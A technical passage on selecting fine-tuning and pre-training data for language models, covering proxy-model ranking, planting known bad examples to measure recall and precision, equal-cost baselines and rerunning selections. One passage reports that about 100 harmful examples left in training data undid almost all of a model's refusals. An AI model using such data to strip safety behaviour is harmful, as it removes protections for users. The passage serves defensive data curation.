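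Copies can also build up in methods that use a count for how many times each example appears in the dataset. An example with a count of zero can gain a copy but cannot lose one, so random errors in the gradient tend to enlarge the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues saw this growth when selecting image-text pairs, and the later datasets could contain many duplicates. They fixed the dataset's size after some updates and drew each batch from eight separate parts of the data, which kept most copies of an example out of the same batch.

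An entropy term or a limit on each weight spreads the weights more evenly, but a limit that is too strict forces the method to give weight to bad examples. The right amount of spread depends on how many good examples the pool contains, which the developer usually doesn't know.

### A proxy model that ranks the data differently

Selecting data with a small model saves computation only if its ranking of the data also suits the final model. SEAL's rankings carried over to a larger model, but changing a small model's training settings can be enough to change its ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on two versions of a web collection, one of which had duplicates removed more strictly. The looser version gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better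 at a slightly higher one.

Curvature can cause such a reversal. If $s$ is the first-order slope and $c$ is the curvature, one training step of size $\eta$ lowers the target loss by $s\eta - c\eta^2/2$. Suppose one dataset has $s = 1$ and $c = 10$, and another has $s = 0.8$ and $c = 2$. The first lowers the loss more at $\eta = 0.01$ (0.0095 against 0.0079) but less at $\eta = 0.1$ (0.05 against 0.07).

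Wang and colleagues recommend training the proxy with a very small learning rate. They compared 23 ways of preparing pre-training data and tuned the larger models separately for each. With a rate at least 30 times smaller than usual, the rank correlation between GPT-2 and a billion-parameter model rose above 0.95, where 1 means that both models rank the preparations in the same order. They prove that a small rate preserves this order only for a simplified type of network as its width grows. A small rate can also bring back short-horizon bias, which made A alone look best in the two-example problem.

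The size of the proxy matters too. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses with those of a 760-million-parameter model. The losses agreed closely even when the proxy used 175 times less computation, but at 370 times less, the agreement weakened on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A proxy could be useful even when its answers were no better than guesses.

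Choosing individual examples seems to need a proxy model closer to the final model than comparing whole datasets does. Khaddaj and colleagues found that selection beat random choice with every proxy they tried, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used a quarter of the final model's computation.

Those experiments all concern pre-training. For fine-tuning, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between selections tested on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. This correlation is useful but still allows large errors. Among ten selections, for example, the one that ranks first on the small model could rank only sixth on the large one. A developer who can afford it should train the final model on several of the selections that rank highest on the small model and compare the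 results.

### Plant known bad examples

The first check is to add bad examples to the pool, run the selection, and count how many of them are removed. The added examples should have the kinds of faults the developer fears and be written in the same style as the rest of the pool. Otherwise the method may succeed by detecting that they came from a different source, as SEAL may have done in its main test. The developer should fix the share of the pool to remove before seeing the results, as they would have to with an unfamiliar pool.

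The numbers in this example are invented. A pool of 10,000 examples includes 500 planted ones. Half of the planted examples are obvious, such as insults, and half are dangerous advice written in the same polite style as the other answers. The method removes 1,000 examples from the pool.

| Examples | In the pool | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious planted | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| Disguised planted | 250 | 155 | 62% |
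| Original | 9,500 | 600 | 6% |

Recall is the share of the planted examples that the method removes, and precision is the share of the removed examples that were planted:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{400}{500} = 80\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{400}{1{,}000} = 40\%.$$

Random removal would catch about 50 planted examples, for a recall of 10% and a precision of 5%, so the method catches eight times as many as chance would. Its precision could not have exceeded 50%, because it had to remove 1,000 examples and only 500 were planted.

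Some of the 600 original examples may be worth removing too. If the developer reads a random 100 of them and finds 20 bad ones, the full 600 probably contain about 120. That would raise the estimated precision to 52%.

For safety, the number of bad examples that remain matters more than the recall. An 80% recall leaves 100 planted examples in the data, 95 of them disguised. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, that many harmful examples undid almost all of a model's refusals. The developer should also plant rare but good examples, such as correct answers in a minority language, and count how many the method discards. The developer must remove all the planted bad examples before the final training run.

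### Compare with simple choices at equal cost

Next, the developer trains separate copies of the final model on the selection and on each of several random samples of the same size, using the same number of steps. The comparison should also include the model before fine-tuning and direct mixing at several ratios, since the theorem by Xiao and colleagues shows an advantage for bi-level selection only when the mixing ratio is poorly tuned.

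Each selected dataset needs its own learning rate. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned the rate for MMLU, the best value was 0.00012 for data selected by LESS and 0.0006 for data selected by metagradient descent. If they had used one rate for both, part of the difference between the methods could have come from the rate.

A fair comparison includes the computation used to select the data. If choosing data takes 20 processor-hours and the final training takes 10, the simple alternatives should also get 30 hours, which they could use to train on more data or try more mixing ratios. In the maths tests by Masiha and colleagues, the iterative methods had equal time to learn their weights, between 9 and 15 hours depending on the model. Equal weighting needed no such search, so the comparison doesn't show what those hours could have achieved if spent another way. More computation also doesn't necessarily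 give a better selection. For Qwen-2-7B, Masiha and colleagues tried searches of 3, 9, 15 and 21 hours, and the best results they report came from 9.

### Repeat the selection

Rerunning the selection with a new random seed changes the order of the data and the noise in the gradients. If the method removes 1,000 of 10,000 examples, two unrelated selections would share about 100 removals by chance. An overlap of 900 would mean the seed hardly matters, whereas at 300 most of the removals would depend on it. The developer should also redraw the target set from the available trusted examples, since a ranking that changes sharply when a few target questions are replaced has probably overfitted them.

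An unstable ranking can still be good, because many sets of weights may give equally good models. Vicol and colleagues found that different approximations to the outer gradient led to different solutions that all fitted the target. The final models' scores across seeds show whether the instability matters. A stable ranking can also be wrong, for example if the target set has the same bias in every run.

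Having another team repeat the comparison is a stronger test. Pan and colleagues found that ScaleBiO beat LESS by 3.7 points on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B. When Masiha and colleagues ran both methods on the same benchmark, LESS scored 74.5% and ScaleBiO 66.2%. The differences in training set-up were enough to reverse the order.

### Test on other data and read the examples

The final test should include data from a source unlike the target set, because a model could do well on data from the target's own source by learning its style. If the target consists of short written refusals, the test could use long conversations, other languages and kinds of harm that the target omits.

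The last check is to read the examples at the top and bottom of the ranking, which can reveal faults that no one thought to plant. Calian and colleagues found private security keys and passages written entirely in capitals among the lowest-scoring texts in DataRater's ranking of the Pile. Reading is most informative when the developer judges each example before seeing its score. The developer should also read examples near the cutoff, where a small change in score can decide whether the method keeps them.

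A developer can estimate how much bad data remains by checking a random sample of the selection, but a small sample can easily miss rare faults. If 100 sampled examples include no bad ones, the true share could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In a selection of 9,000 examples, that would be 270 bad ones. To look for rare faults, the developer can search the selection for the examples most similar to the planted ones that the method missed.
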